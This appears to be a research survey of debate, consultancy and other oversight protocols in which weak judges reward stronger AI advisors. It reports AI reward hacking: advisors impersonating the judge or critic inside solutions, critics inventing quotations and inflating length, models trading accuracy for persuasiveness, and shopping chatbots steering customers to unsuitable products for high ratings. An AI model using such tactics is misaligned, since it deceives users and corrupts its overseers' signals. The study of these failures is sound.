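The judges who asked consultants for random parts of a story were trying to learn something the consultant hadn't selected. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* turns a similar idea into a protocol. A person repeatedly chooses something to check, and a language model supplies the details she asks for. She accepts the claim once enough checks have passed, and rejects it as soon as one fails or if she runs out of rounds first. She can also ask for explanations, but they don't count as evidence, however convincing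 they are.

The guarantee depends on how often a check can pass a false claim and how often the person carries out a check wrongly. Someone must supply both numbers for each kind of task. Given limits on both, the paper bounds the chance that she will ever accept a false claim, whatever strategy the model uses. It also gives a minimum chance that she will accept a true one, found by multiplying together each round's probability that the model answers adequately and the person checks correctly.

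Suppose each check exposes a false claim at least half the time, the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks, and the model always supplies the details she needs. A false claim then passes one check at most 52% of the time and five in a row at most 3.8% of the time. A true claim passes all five at least 90% of the time. With ten checks, the limit for a false claim falls to about 0.1%, but the minimum for a true claim also falls to 82%. Longer reviews may also tire the person and make mistakes more likely.

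Splitting a task into smaller checks can help if those checks are much easier. In one of the paper's examples, which assumes figures for each task's difficulty, five random checks of a matrix multiplication meet both error targets, while doing the whole multiplication with the same effort does not. But people may judge small steps badly too. The paper cites experiments by Saunders and colleagues in which each person saw one step of an argument. The participants' judgments of the steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

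The checks also need a good chance of finding the problem. In the paper's example, someone looks for conflicts in a conference schedule by checking randomly chosen requirements. If only one requirement out of 100 fails, she would need about 300 independent random checks to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Checking all 100 would take a third of the work. The judges in the story experiments faced similar odds, because a consultant could quote at most about 1.8% of an average story in a round. A random request would therefore rarely turn up a single decisive passage.

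Approval could be a much better reward where good checks exist. In the example with five checks, an advisor rewarded whenever the person accepts its claim would be rewarded for at most 3.8% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. By comparison, judges in the COVID-19 consultancies ended up agreeing with 63% of the false claims and 84% of the true ones. The paper tests its protocol only in simulations between language models, so it has no measurements of how often people make mistakes. The manager's problem is more basic, because she doesn't know of any check on her advisor's two pages that would fail at a known rate if the dressing didn't work.

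## Debate and consultancy with model judges

Training an advisor takes far more verdicts than people have time to give, so models will probably do most of the judging. Irving and colleagues anticipated this in their original debate proposal and suggested training a model to predict the human judge's verdicts. Model judges also let researchers run thousands of sessions and vary how much weaker the judge is than its advisors.

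In the original game, two advisors each answer a question, then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, Bob wins. The judge doesn't have to compare every destination, because a good debater who knew of a better one would have named it at the start.

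Irving and colleagues also proved that debate can in theory solve every problem in PSPACE, the larger of the two classes in Shah's comparison. A single advisor only has to find an argument that passes the judge's check, but a debater's argument must still pass after any reply the opponent makes, and each further turn adds another such condition. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly and that the judge never gets a check wrong, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy.

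"AI Safety via Debate" reports one experiment with a model judge, a small image classifier that had to identify handwritten digits. When the judge saw four random pixels of an image, it named the right digit 48.2% of the time. When two debaters competed to convince it and chose the four pixels between them, it was right 85.2% of the time. The experiment did not test a single advisor choosing all four pixels.

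### Weak models judging stronger ones

Kenton and colleagues ran a much broader test in 2024, using nine sets of two-choice questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro played the advisors, and the same model and three weaker ones served as judges. For some questions, only the advisors could read the article containing the answer. For the others, including those on mathematics and logic, the judge saw everything the advisors saw.

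Debate beat consultancy across the tasks, but the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which makes consultancy easy to beat. A judge answering alone is a harder baseline to beat. When the article was hidden from the judge, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though showing the judge the article helped more. When nothing was hidden, one judge gained slightly from debate on the text questions, another showed no significant gain, and the strongest and weakest judges did worse with debate than alone.

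Neither extra turns nor picking the most persuasive of four drafts made a significant difference. The judge's reasoning was often at fault. Kenton and colleagues read 12 logic-puzzle debates that their strongest judge had decided wrongly, and found that the judge had made a logical error in 11 of them. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information.

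They also studied cases where the advisor argued for the answer it believed, reusing the sessions in which the assigned answer matched the one the advisor gave when asked directly. The advisor's own answer was right on 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images. The judge was equally convinced whether the advisor's answer was right or wrong. These advisors were mistaken rather than lying, but rewarding them for the judge's agreement would still reinforce their mistakes.

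When a second advisor argued for the other answer, the judge became much better at noticing that the first had chosen wrongly, and slightly worse at accepting a right choice. Judge accuracy can hide this benefit. If an advisor is right 84% of the time, a judge who becomes 5 percentage points less likely to accept its right answers must become 26 points more likely to reject its wrong ones to keep the same accuracy. Some of the weaker judges were less accurate with the second advisor than without it.

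### Measuring the reward for telling the truth

Kenton and colleagues later corrected an error in how they had picked out the open consultancy sessions. After the correction, the weak judges were about as accurate as the advisor. A judge can match the advisor's accuracy by believing whatever it says, as the judge does in OpenTrust, where the advisor has no reason to be honest.

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore measure protocols by their *agent score difference*, which is the reward for arguing for the true answer minus the reward for arguing for the false one:

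agent score difference = log *p*₁ − log *p*₀

Here *p*₁ is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an advisor argues for it, and *p*₀ is the probability it gives the false answer after an advisor argues for that one. In the earlier example, where these were 80% and 60%, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29, using natural logarithms. The two probabilities can add up to more than 1 because they come from separate sessions. Under OpenTrust, both are 1, so the difference is zero.

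The effect of a 0.29 difference depends on how strongly the advisor responds to reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues model the odds that the advisor argues for the truth as *e*^(*d*/*t*), where *d* is the agent score difference and *t* is a temperature, with higher values making the advisor's choice more random. The advisor would argue for the truth 57% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 95% of the time at 0.1. If the difference were −0.29, the advisor would argue for the falsehood 95% of the time at a temperature of 0.1, so under hard training the sign of the difference matters more than its size.

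To test the measure, they took 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and had a model write a plausible wrong answer to each. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The advisors were three stronger models, two of which ran both with and without a calculator. To avoid infinite scores, they replaced the logarithms with Brier scores. By their formula, the agent score difference is then twice the gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀.

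| Protocol | Agent score difference | Gap between *p*₁ and *p*₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One-sided argument, no questions | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy with questions (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

In the "judge alone" row, an advisor's reward is the probability the judge already gives its answer. This rewards truth quite well here because the unaided judge gave the true answer a probability of about 81% on average. Debate added only 7 to 9 points to the gap, and a one-sided argument, the researchers' stand-in for RLHF, added nothing.

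Consultancy did far worse than the one-sided argument, although it let the judge question the advisor. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that interaction made the judge easier to manipulate. But some of the drop may come from their instructions. They told the consultants, but not the other advisors, that it didn't matter whether their arguments were correct.

The measure is also limited because it relies on models that argue for the truth or the falsehood on request, and a model playing a liar may lie less well than one that has learned to lie in training. Even if the truth earns more on average, the falsehood may earn more on some questions, and an advisor free to choose its side would pick the falsehood on those. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest that future work also look at the worst cases.

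Another option is to measure the accuracy of the advisor that a protocol would produce. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, do this without training, by generating many candidate answers and arguments and keeping the ones that do best. Adding a critic made the chosen answers more accurate, but optimising the critic as well led to little further improvement.

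### Judges that already know the answer

Newer model judges raise a different problem, because they can often answer the question correctly before the debate starts. Carro and colleagues had both models and people judge their debates about science and technology. Claude Opus 4.5 again argued both sides.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
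| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma, a small open model, were statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better in consultancy, where its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6%. A judge that is already right 85% of the time has many more right answers to lose than wrong ones to correct. The human judges started at 41%, so they had much more to gain from listening.

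To imitate people with mistaken opinions, Carro and colleagues also told some judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. Under this instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because a judge that keeps its false belief may just be following instructions.

Using several judges helped only when they came from different models. After seven judges drawn from different models discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The accuracy of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, although that drop could be due to chance. In panels of copies, a judge in the minority was more likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one. A developer who rewards an advisor for convincing a panel of identical models may therefore be rewarding conformity among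 the judges.

### When a critic helps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps a weak judge produce better labels for rewarding a stronger model. One advisor writes a solution and argues for it, and a second, the critic, says whether it agrees and why. The judge then labels the solution correct or incorrect. The consultancy comparison has no critic, but the advisor still defends its own solution, so no advisor has to argue for an answer it would label incorrect.

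The experiments used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids. The judges were scored by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions. If an advisor is right 60% of the time, a judge that approves everything is 60% accurate but has a macro-F1 of only 0.375.

The last two columns below show how often the judge checked the solution for itself in a sample of cases where its verdict was right.

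| Advisors and judge | Task | Debate's gain in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checks in consultancy | Judge checks in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

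The gains in the first three rows are statistically significant, though the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In those three pairs, debate lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7.3 to 10.0 points, while its rejection rate for right solutions stayed about the same. The drop in wrong approvals matters for training because approving a wrong solution teaches the advisor to produce more like it.

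Elasky and colleagues attribute the split to what they call a usable advantage, which requires the critic to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge to check the critic's objections instead of repeating them. The last two pairs met neither condition. Their critics were no better than a judge who saw only the solution, and the judges did less checking of their own once a critic joined in. The explanation is plausible, but five pairs are too few to establish it. The first three pairs are also the most capable, so general ability might account for the same pattern.

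Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first message. In the three pairs where debate helped, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, a second consultant did not give the same benefit as a critic, because it added another argument in favour but no independent check.

Even the successful judges may have been deferring to the critic, since their macro-F1 came within 3 points of the critic's. In a later analysis of the stronger Qwen pair, the judge's recall, roughly the share of solutions it labelled correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic probably makes its mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop even without deference. But a judge that repeats its critic's errors is safe only while the critic is trying to be right. In these experiments the critic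 was free to agree and was not rewarded for winning, so one reader called the set-up a scaffolded grader rather than a debate.

The researchers later added mathematics problems, which complicate the comparison with consultancy. For the two gpt-oss models, debate scored 0.746 and consultancy 0.682, but the same judge scored 0.750 when it saw only the solution, without any argument. The critic therefore only undid the damage from the advisor's defence of its own work. A manager choosing wound dressings in the same position would do as well by reading only the recommendation, without the two pages of argument.

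These experiments tested the labels but did not train a model on them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran such training in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* and found that debate slowed the advisor's exploitation of a weaker judge.

### Judges that know the evidence was selected

An experiment from August 2026 returned to the image game and added the missing comparison with a single advisor. It divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four of them. There were ten possible answers, such as the digits 0 to 9. In consultancy, the advisor named an answer and picked the four cells that made the judge most confident in it. In debate, the advisor named an answer and an opponent picked two of the four cells to make the judge doubt it. The players were search programs that could calculate how the judge would react to any choice of cells, so they represent advisors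 that have optimised against the judge almost perfectly.

The researchers could also weaken this optimisation by having a player choose at random from its best 10, 100 or 1,000 options, or from all of them at the lowest setting, instead of always taking the best one. The main measure was how often the advisor named the true answer, since a trained advisor's answers are what users would get.

The first judge was trained on random cells and then kept fixed. As optimisation increased, consultancy became less accurate on all six sets of images, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points, because the advisor had found rare combinations of cells that made a false answer look certain. Debate's accuracy stayed roughly level because the opponent could disrupt those combinations with its own choice of cells. At the highest level of optimisation, debate was 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points more accurate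 than consultancy.

Yet debate hardly improved on the lowest setting, which involves no optimisation. There, the advisor names the answer the judge finds most likely on average across all 58,905 possible sets of four cells. Debate never beat that by more than 2.9 points, though a helper who chose the best cells for each digit could raise the judge's accuracy from 61% to 99%. The opponent mostly kept the advisor from exploiting the judge, but didn't help the judge reach answers beyond those it could get by averaging its own guesses.

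The researchers then trained judges to predict the true answers from the cells that each protocol produced. The players adapted to the judge as it changed. These judges could also see which answer the advisor had named.

| Accuracy of the advisor's answer | Handwritten digits | Altered clothing images |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 94.4% | 75.5% |
| Debate, two turns | 93.4% to 94.1% | 75.4% to 76.2% |
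| Debate, four turns | 88.3% to 88.9% | 65.5% to 67.5% |

With a trained judge, debate no longer had a clear advantage over consultancy. The fixed judge had treated four hand-picked cells as a random sample, the same mistake the manager makes when she sees one successful trial and doesn't ask about the others. A trained judge learns how convincing an advisor can make a false answer look and discounts the evidence, much as Milgrom's buyer discounts the data a salesman chooses to show. A lone advisor facing such a judge already has good reason to name the true answer, so adding an opponent makes little difference.

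As with OpenTrust, these judges mostly believed the advisor, and their verdicts matched its answers almost exactly. But they still lowered their confidence when the cells contradicted the advisor's claim, which was enough to make false answers a poor choice for the advisor. Knowing which player had revealed which cell made little difference to the judge, though it helped more when the judge couldn't see the advisor's answer. In one version of two-turn debate on the digits, this knowledge raised the judge's accuracy from 87.0% to 92.3%.

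Small changes to the rules could ruin the result. In one version, the opponent also named an answer, and each player's reward was the judge's confidence in that player's answer minus the judge's confidence in the other player's. When both players named the same answer, as they often did, both received zero whatever they revealed, so they had no reason to reveal anything useful. Judges who couldn't see the named answers were right only about 58% of the time. In another version, the researchers trained the judge to predict only whether the advisor was correct. Most of the advisors ended up with chance accuracy, about 10%, while the judge's predictions kept improving. This was possible because a judge can easily predict whether an advisor is correct when the advisor is nearly always wrong.

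Debate may still be useful when the judge is wary. The judges were small image classifiers, and a more capable judge might benefit more from an opponent. Random cells are also informative in a way that random lines from a medical library wouldn't be. Most importantly, the judges trained on thousands of images with known answers, which taught them how much to discount the evidence. The manager can be told that her advisor selects its evidence, but without similar cases to learn from, she can't tell how much to discount it, so an opponent might help her more than it would help a trained judge.

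### Should the advisor choose its side?

The advisors in the image experiment chose which answer to defend, as in Roger's *Open consultancy*. After training, users take the advisor's choice as the answer and no longer need the judge.

One argument for the scheme is that it averages out the judge's random errors. Suppose a judge scores true arguments at 60 on average and false ones at 50, but each score varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 20. If the side with the higher score wins the debate, the true side wins only about 64% of the time. An advisor that can't predict the variation does best by choosing the true side every time. Roger admits that the example unrealistically assumes that hearing the two arguments side by side doesn't help the judge.

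Choosing a side also lets the advisor reason before it commits. If a question depends on a long calculation, an advisor with an assigned answer may prove itself wrong by working through it, so an advisor that can choose has good reason to do the calculation first and then defend the result. Choosing may also make the advisor more persuasive, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that models argue better for what they believe. That helps the judge only when the belief is true, and the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study couldn't tell whether it was.

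One objection to the scheme is that the falsehood may be easier to argue for. One critic pointed out that he could give a non-expert a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational. A debate forces the judge to compare the two arguments, whereas a consultancy judge might accept either one. When the false argument is more convincing, an advisor with randomly assigned sides at least argues for the truth half the time. Roger replied that nobody should consult an AI on questions where the judge has no useful signal. However, the judge would need a way to recognise those questions. Roger accepted that debate will probably work better than open consultancy for very capable advisors.

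Random assignment also keeps experiments easy to interpret, because a judge can't do well just by deferring to an advisor that is usually right. Another researcher made this point in reply to Roger, and added that debate can also let a model choose its answer. The model can be trained to win debates, so that it chooses the answer it predicts it can defend best against an opponent. Roger had suggested a similar method, in which an advisor learns to predict how a debate would end and gives that outcome as its answer.

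If the judge is trained on open consultancy sessions and the advisor is usually right, the judge may learn to trust it completely. Every answer then earns the full reward, and training stops improving the advisor. Roger's solution is to train the judge on sessions with randomly assigned sides, so that it learns to rate the argument rather than trust the advisor's choice of side. This requires questions that have known answers and resemble the real questions.

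Whether an advisor would stay honest under this scheme depends on which arguments it finds after long training. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* found that consultants with the right answer convinced model judges much more often than those with the wrong answer, but the gap narrowed when each consultant could submit the best of more drafts. Roger has proposed testing this directly by training an advisor to be convincing, letting it pick its side, and adding a small bonus for wrong answers. If the advisor still chose the truth, the judge's approval would be giving it a substantial incentive to be honest, but if the small bonus were enough to make it lie, its earlier honesty would have been mostly luck.

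## Advisors optimised to move a judge's beliefs

The language models in those debates and consultancies were mostly prompted to argue. An advisor that has learned from a judge's reactions may argue very differently. Researchers have now optimised advisors using the reactions of voters, model judges and simulated shoppers.

### Picking the most persuasive reply

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had UK adults talk to a language model that argued for a political stance fixed in advance. Their three experiments had a combined sample of 76,977. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no such conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

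The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a conversation would be from what the two sides had said so far. At each turn, the advisor wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the reward model selected the one with the highest predicted persuasiveness. This is a mild form of optimisation because it changed which replies participants saw but did not change the advisor. In effect, the method rewards moving beliefs toward the assigned stance, whether or not that stance is right.

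They tested the method on a small and a large Llama 3.1 model. As an alternative, they fine-tuned the same models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations.

| Method | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model picks each reply | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |

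With the reward model, the advisors also made 1.15 more checkable claims per conversation. The small model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching or exceeding that of the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Giving models personal details about the participant added only 0.43 points. The reward model helped less with models already heavily trained by their developers, adding 0.63 points on average. Those models may give more consistent replies, which would give the reward model less variety to choose from.

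Prompting reduced accuracy much more than the reward model did. Each conversation used one of eight prompts, chosen at random, and the most persuasive one told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence. Its effect averaged 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 with the other prompts, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, that share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another.

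These figures come from the preprint. The abstract of the *Science* version, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, reports the same pattern, with accuracy falling where post-training and prompting made models more persuasive. The fact-checker was a language model with web search, whose ratings on a sample of 198 messages correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

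### Why more claims can carry less information

Across the eight prompts, each extra claim went with about 0.30 points more persuasion, but this doesn't necessarily mean that the models persuaded people by informing them. When GPT-4o made about 25 claims with 62% accuracy, roughly 15 were accurate and 10 were inaccurate. Ten claims with 78% accuracy would include about 8 accurate ones and 2 inaccurate ones. A reader who can't tell which claims are accurate may learn less from the longer list, even though it contains more accurate claims.

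Suppose each claim answers a separate yes-or-no question on which the reader starts at 50%. If she knows how reliable the source is, a claim from a source that is right 78% of the time lowers her entropy by 0.24 bits. A claim from a source that is right 62% of the time lowers it by only 0.04 bits. If she doesn't know and believes every claim with 90% confidence, an entropy reward favours the worse list:

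| | 10 claims, 78% accurate | 25 claims, 62% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Information for a reader who knows the accuracy | 2.4 bits | 1.0 bits |
| Entropy reward if she believes each claim at 90% | 5.3 bits | 13.3 bits |
| Her expected score gain if she believes each claim at 90% | 1.5 bits | −8.9 bits |

Real claims also overlap and repeat what the reader already knows, so counting them overstates what she could learn.

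The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to use fabricated information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that models may run out of reliable facts as they make more claims. If so, a developer could penalise false claims without losing much persuasive power. The advisor would then be more accurate, but it could still choose only the facts that suit its side.

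The number of claims probably explains only part of the reward model's effect. At 0.30 points per claim, 1.15 extra claims would add about 0.35 points, but the reward model added 2.32. It must also have favoured something else, unless the extra claims were unusually persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion across all their conditions. The link between facts and persuasion may also be weaker in newer models.

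The researchers also looked for the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The models made more claims per conversation (22.1 instead of 5.6), and more of those claims were inaccurate (29.7% instead of 16.0%). In a separate follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month.

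These experiments can't show whether people ended up nearer the truth, because political opinions have no correct answers to check them against. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested beliefs that can be checked. GPT-4.1 talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception that each of them held. Telling people beforehand that the model was biased against their party reduced the correction by 28%. The experiment didn't optimise the advisor, but it shows another weakness of rewarding belief movement. An advisor would receive less reward for equally good corrections when people distrusted it for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

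### Training on a judge's confidence

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained the advisor itself, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It argued about short stories that the judge couldn't read, as in the human experiments by Michael and colleagues. Its reward was the judge's final confidence in the answer the model was defending. At each turn, the model wrote two speeches, the researchers played out the rest of the session from each, and training made the speech that led to the higher reward more likely.

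The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers first fine-tuned on verdicts from earlier debates and consultancies. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although the consultants had the right answer only half the time.

Training made both kinds of advisor more convincing. The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate, even though training didn't use the correct answers. The consultant's success rate rose from 36% to 50%, but the judge's accuracy showed no clear change.

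The consultant was defending the right answer half the time, so it could reach a 50% success rate without fooling the judge. The judge had been too sceptical of the untrained consultant, and training mainly overcame that scepticism. Longer training might have pushed the success rate well above 50%, and the extra reward would then have had to come from convincing the judge of false answers.

The consultants did learn some bad habits, though. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% fewer, although that drop was barely significant, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech repeated quotes from their first. The researchers also tested the advisors on GPT-4o, which had not been used in training. Success with the original judge correlated with success with GPT-4o at 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants,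 which suggests that the consultants had partly learned the quirks of one judge.

Debate's advantage over a single consultant came mostly from showing the judge the evidence for both answers, and rebuttals added little. The judge was right 68% of the time after hearing one consultant and 77% of the time after a debate. It was right 75% of the time after reading two consultants' speeches side by side, one for each answer, even though neither consultant had seen the other's case.

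### Rising reward and falling accuracy

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues reported debate training that used stronger models and much heavier optimisation. An advisor from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family wrote out solutions to competition-style maths problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged each solution eight times, and the advisor's reward was the share of those verdicts in its favour. The judge did not change during training. It could solve about 67% of the test problems on its own. The advisor started slightly below that level but soon passed it.

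In the debate version, a critic argued against the solution before the judge voted. The critic was the same model with a different prompt, and its reward was the share of verdicts against the solution. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that rewarded the advisor for being right.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on test problems | After the peak |
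|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% | Accuracy falls |
| Judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% | Accuracy holds |
| Correct answers | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

When the reward was based on the judge's verdict alone, it kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Using correct answers instead gave a peak 4.7 points higher. Debate closed 2.1 points of that gap, which Kenton and colleagues report as 45%. They put the probability that debate peaks higher than the verdict alone at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

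The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. A developer without correct answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and the rising reward is a reason to keep optimising. The medical advisor's developer would have no correct answers for at least a year.

The advisor trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or an opposing critic. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and skipped steps. The judge was the same model throughout, but the advisor's solutions made it check less. Its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

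The critic may not be the only thing that prevented this. The debate version used a learning rate four times lower, and only about half of each batch trained the advisor to write solutions. These differences alone might have delayed the hacking. Training a lone advisor with the same learning rate and the same share of each batch would help separate the two explanations.

Another experiment gives some evidence that the argument itself helped. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than 50 words. Its verdicts deteriorated fastest without a critic, more slowly with one, and least when the advisor could also answer the critique. With that extra turn, the advisor nearly matched the accuracy it had reached in ordinary debate with the normal judge.

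### The critic hacks the judge too

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques until it won on almost every problem, because the judge treated length as a sign of quality. Kenton and colleagues report that accuracy collapsed in these runs, since an advisor that loses whether or not its solution is right isn't rewarded for getting it right.

The researchers responded by penalising critiques of more than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The critic could still reason at any length in private. This kept the game balanced, but a short limit might prevent the critic from explaining a subtle error. The researchers think that with current models and protocols, debaters will hack the judge unless something restricts them.

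The critic still tried shortcuts within the limit. It used bold type and capital letters, and demanded that the judge reject the solution because of a "catastrophic" flaw. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming them lowered its reward. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the advisor had misread the problem.

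Kenton and colleagues accept some dishonesty from the critic because they discard it after training and keep only the advisor's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer who argues the client's case whether or not the client is guilty. If the critic attacks every solution, the advisor has to write solutions that can survive an unfair attack. In one test with the weakened judge, they told the advisor to give wrong answers and the critic to mislead the judge. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, but the advisor learned to ignore its instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as in ordinary debate.

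That defence doesn't apply to someone who reads the debate to make a decision, because a protocol can train a good advisor and still inform a judge poorly. If the hospital manager consulted two such advisors about the wound dressing, she would have to work out for herself which accusations were false.

Two simpler remedies made the hacking worse. One had the judge pick the better of two solutions, and the other had the advisor set out its solution in short numbered steps. Using a critic that wasn't trained alongside the advisor worked no better than using no critic.

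Another possibility is to update the judge when the advisor starts to exploit it. Ye and Benton had models write short stories and plans for alignment research, tasks with no answer key. A weak model graded the work, and a much stronger one stood in for a human expert. When the weak grader was kept fixed, the expert's scores began to fall within a few hundred training steps. Stopping training at the best point recovered only 8% of the possible improvement for stories and 39% for research plans. Retraining the grader on fresh expert reviews as the advisor changed recovered about 80% for stories, using up to 20 times fewer reviews than training directly on the expert's scores. For research plans, it recovered the full improvement with ten times fewer reviews.

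The reviews had to include the expert's reasoning, because graders that learned only from its scores were much easier to exploit. This approach could suit a hospital with a few specialists who have time to review a sample of the advisor's work. It can't help with questions that the specialists would get wrong.

### Asking for feedback after the outcome

In reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), Liang and colleagues keep the usual kind of rating but collect it later. After talking to the advisor, a simulated customer decides what to buy, and a language model then simulates whether the purchase meets her requirement. She rates the advisor only after learning the result.

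The researchers trained shopping chatbots this way and compared them with chatbots trained on immediate ratings. Both measures in the table run from −1 to 1. True utility is −1 for buying a product that lacks the required feature and 0 for buying nothing. Buying a suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how its price compares with the cheapest suitable product's.

| Training of a 7-billion-parameter chatbot | Customer's rating | True utility |
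|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Hindsight ratings, large simulator | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Hindsight ratings, chatbot's own model as simulator | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings got nearly perfect scores while steering most customers to unsuitable products. Hindsight training lowered the ratings and raised true utility above zero. It also did better in tests with restaurant recommendations and online courses.

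In the study with 200 people, half used a chatbot trained with hindsight. Just after choosing a product, they rated the chatbot 3.69 out of 5, almost the same as the other group rated theirs, since people had little way of telling the two chatbots apart at that point. Once they knew whether the product was suitable, their ratings stayed level at 3.71, while the other group's fell by more than a point. Their true utility averaged 0.43, while the other group's was negative, and 23% regretted their choice, compared with 64%. Their immediate ratings also correlated significantly with true utility. The study used only ten shopping scenarios and pre-written chatbot replies, so it didn't test longer or less predictable conversations.

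The theory behind RLHS includes a limit on how much an evaluator can miss by looking only part of the way into the future. If she sees *N* steps of real outcomes after the conversation, the difference she measures between two advisors can be wrong by at most

*γ*^(*N*+1) × (range of possible rewards per step) / (1 − *γ*)

where *γ* is how much each step counts relative to the one before. For example, suppose each month counts 90% as much as the previous month and monthly rewards can differ by at most 1. The total difference between two advisors can be at most 10. Someone who waits 12 months can misjudge that difference by up to 2.5, and someone who waits 36 months by up to 0.2. A rating given straight after the conversation is the extreme case, where nearly all the value still lies ahead.

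### When the simulation is wrong

The formula assumes that the evaluator sees real outcomes. When outcomes are simulated, Liang and colleagues rely on a simulator that is independent of the conversation, so nothing the advisor says can change the predicted outcome of a given purchase. The prediction may be wrong, but the advisor cannot bias it in its own favour.

The test with the chatbot's own model partly supports this. That model simulated outcomes less accurately than the large one, yet true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. But the outcomes in these tests depended on product features the researchers had specified, such as whether a television had 8K resolution. Simulating whether a new dressing will reduce infections is much harder, and a model with no trial data may get it badly wrong.

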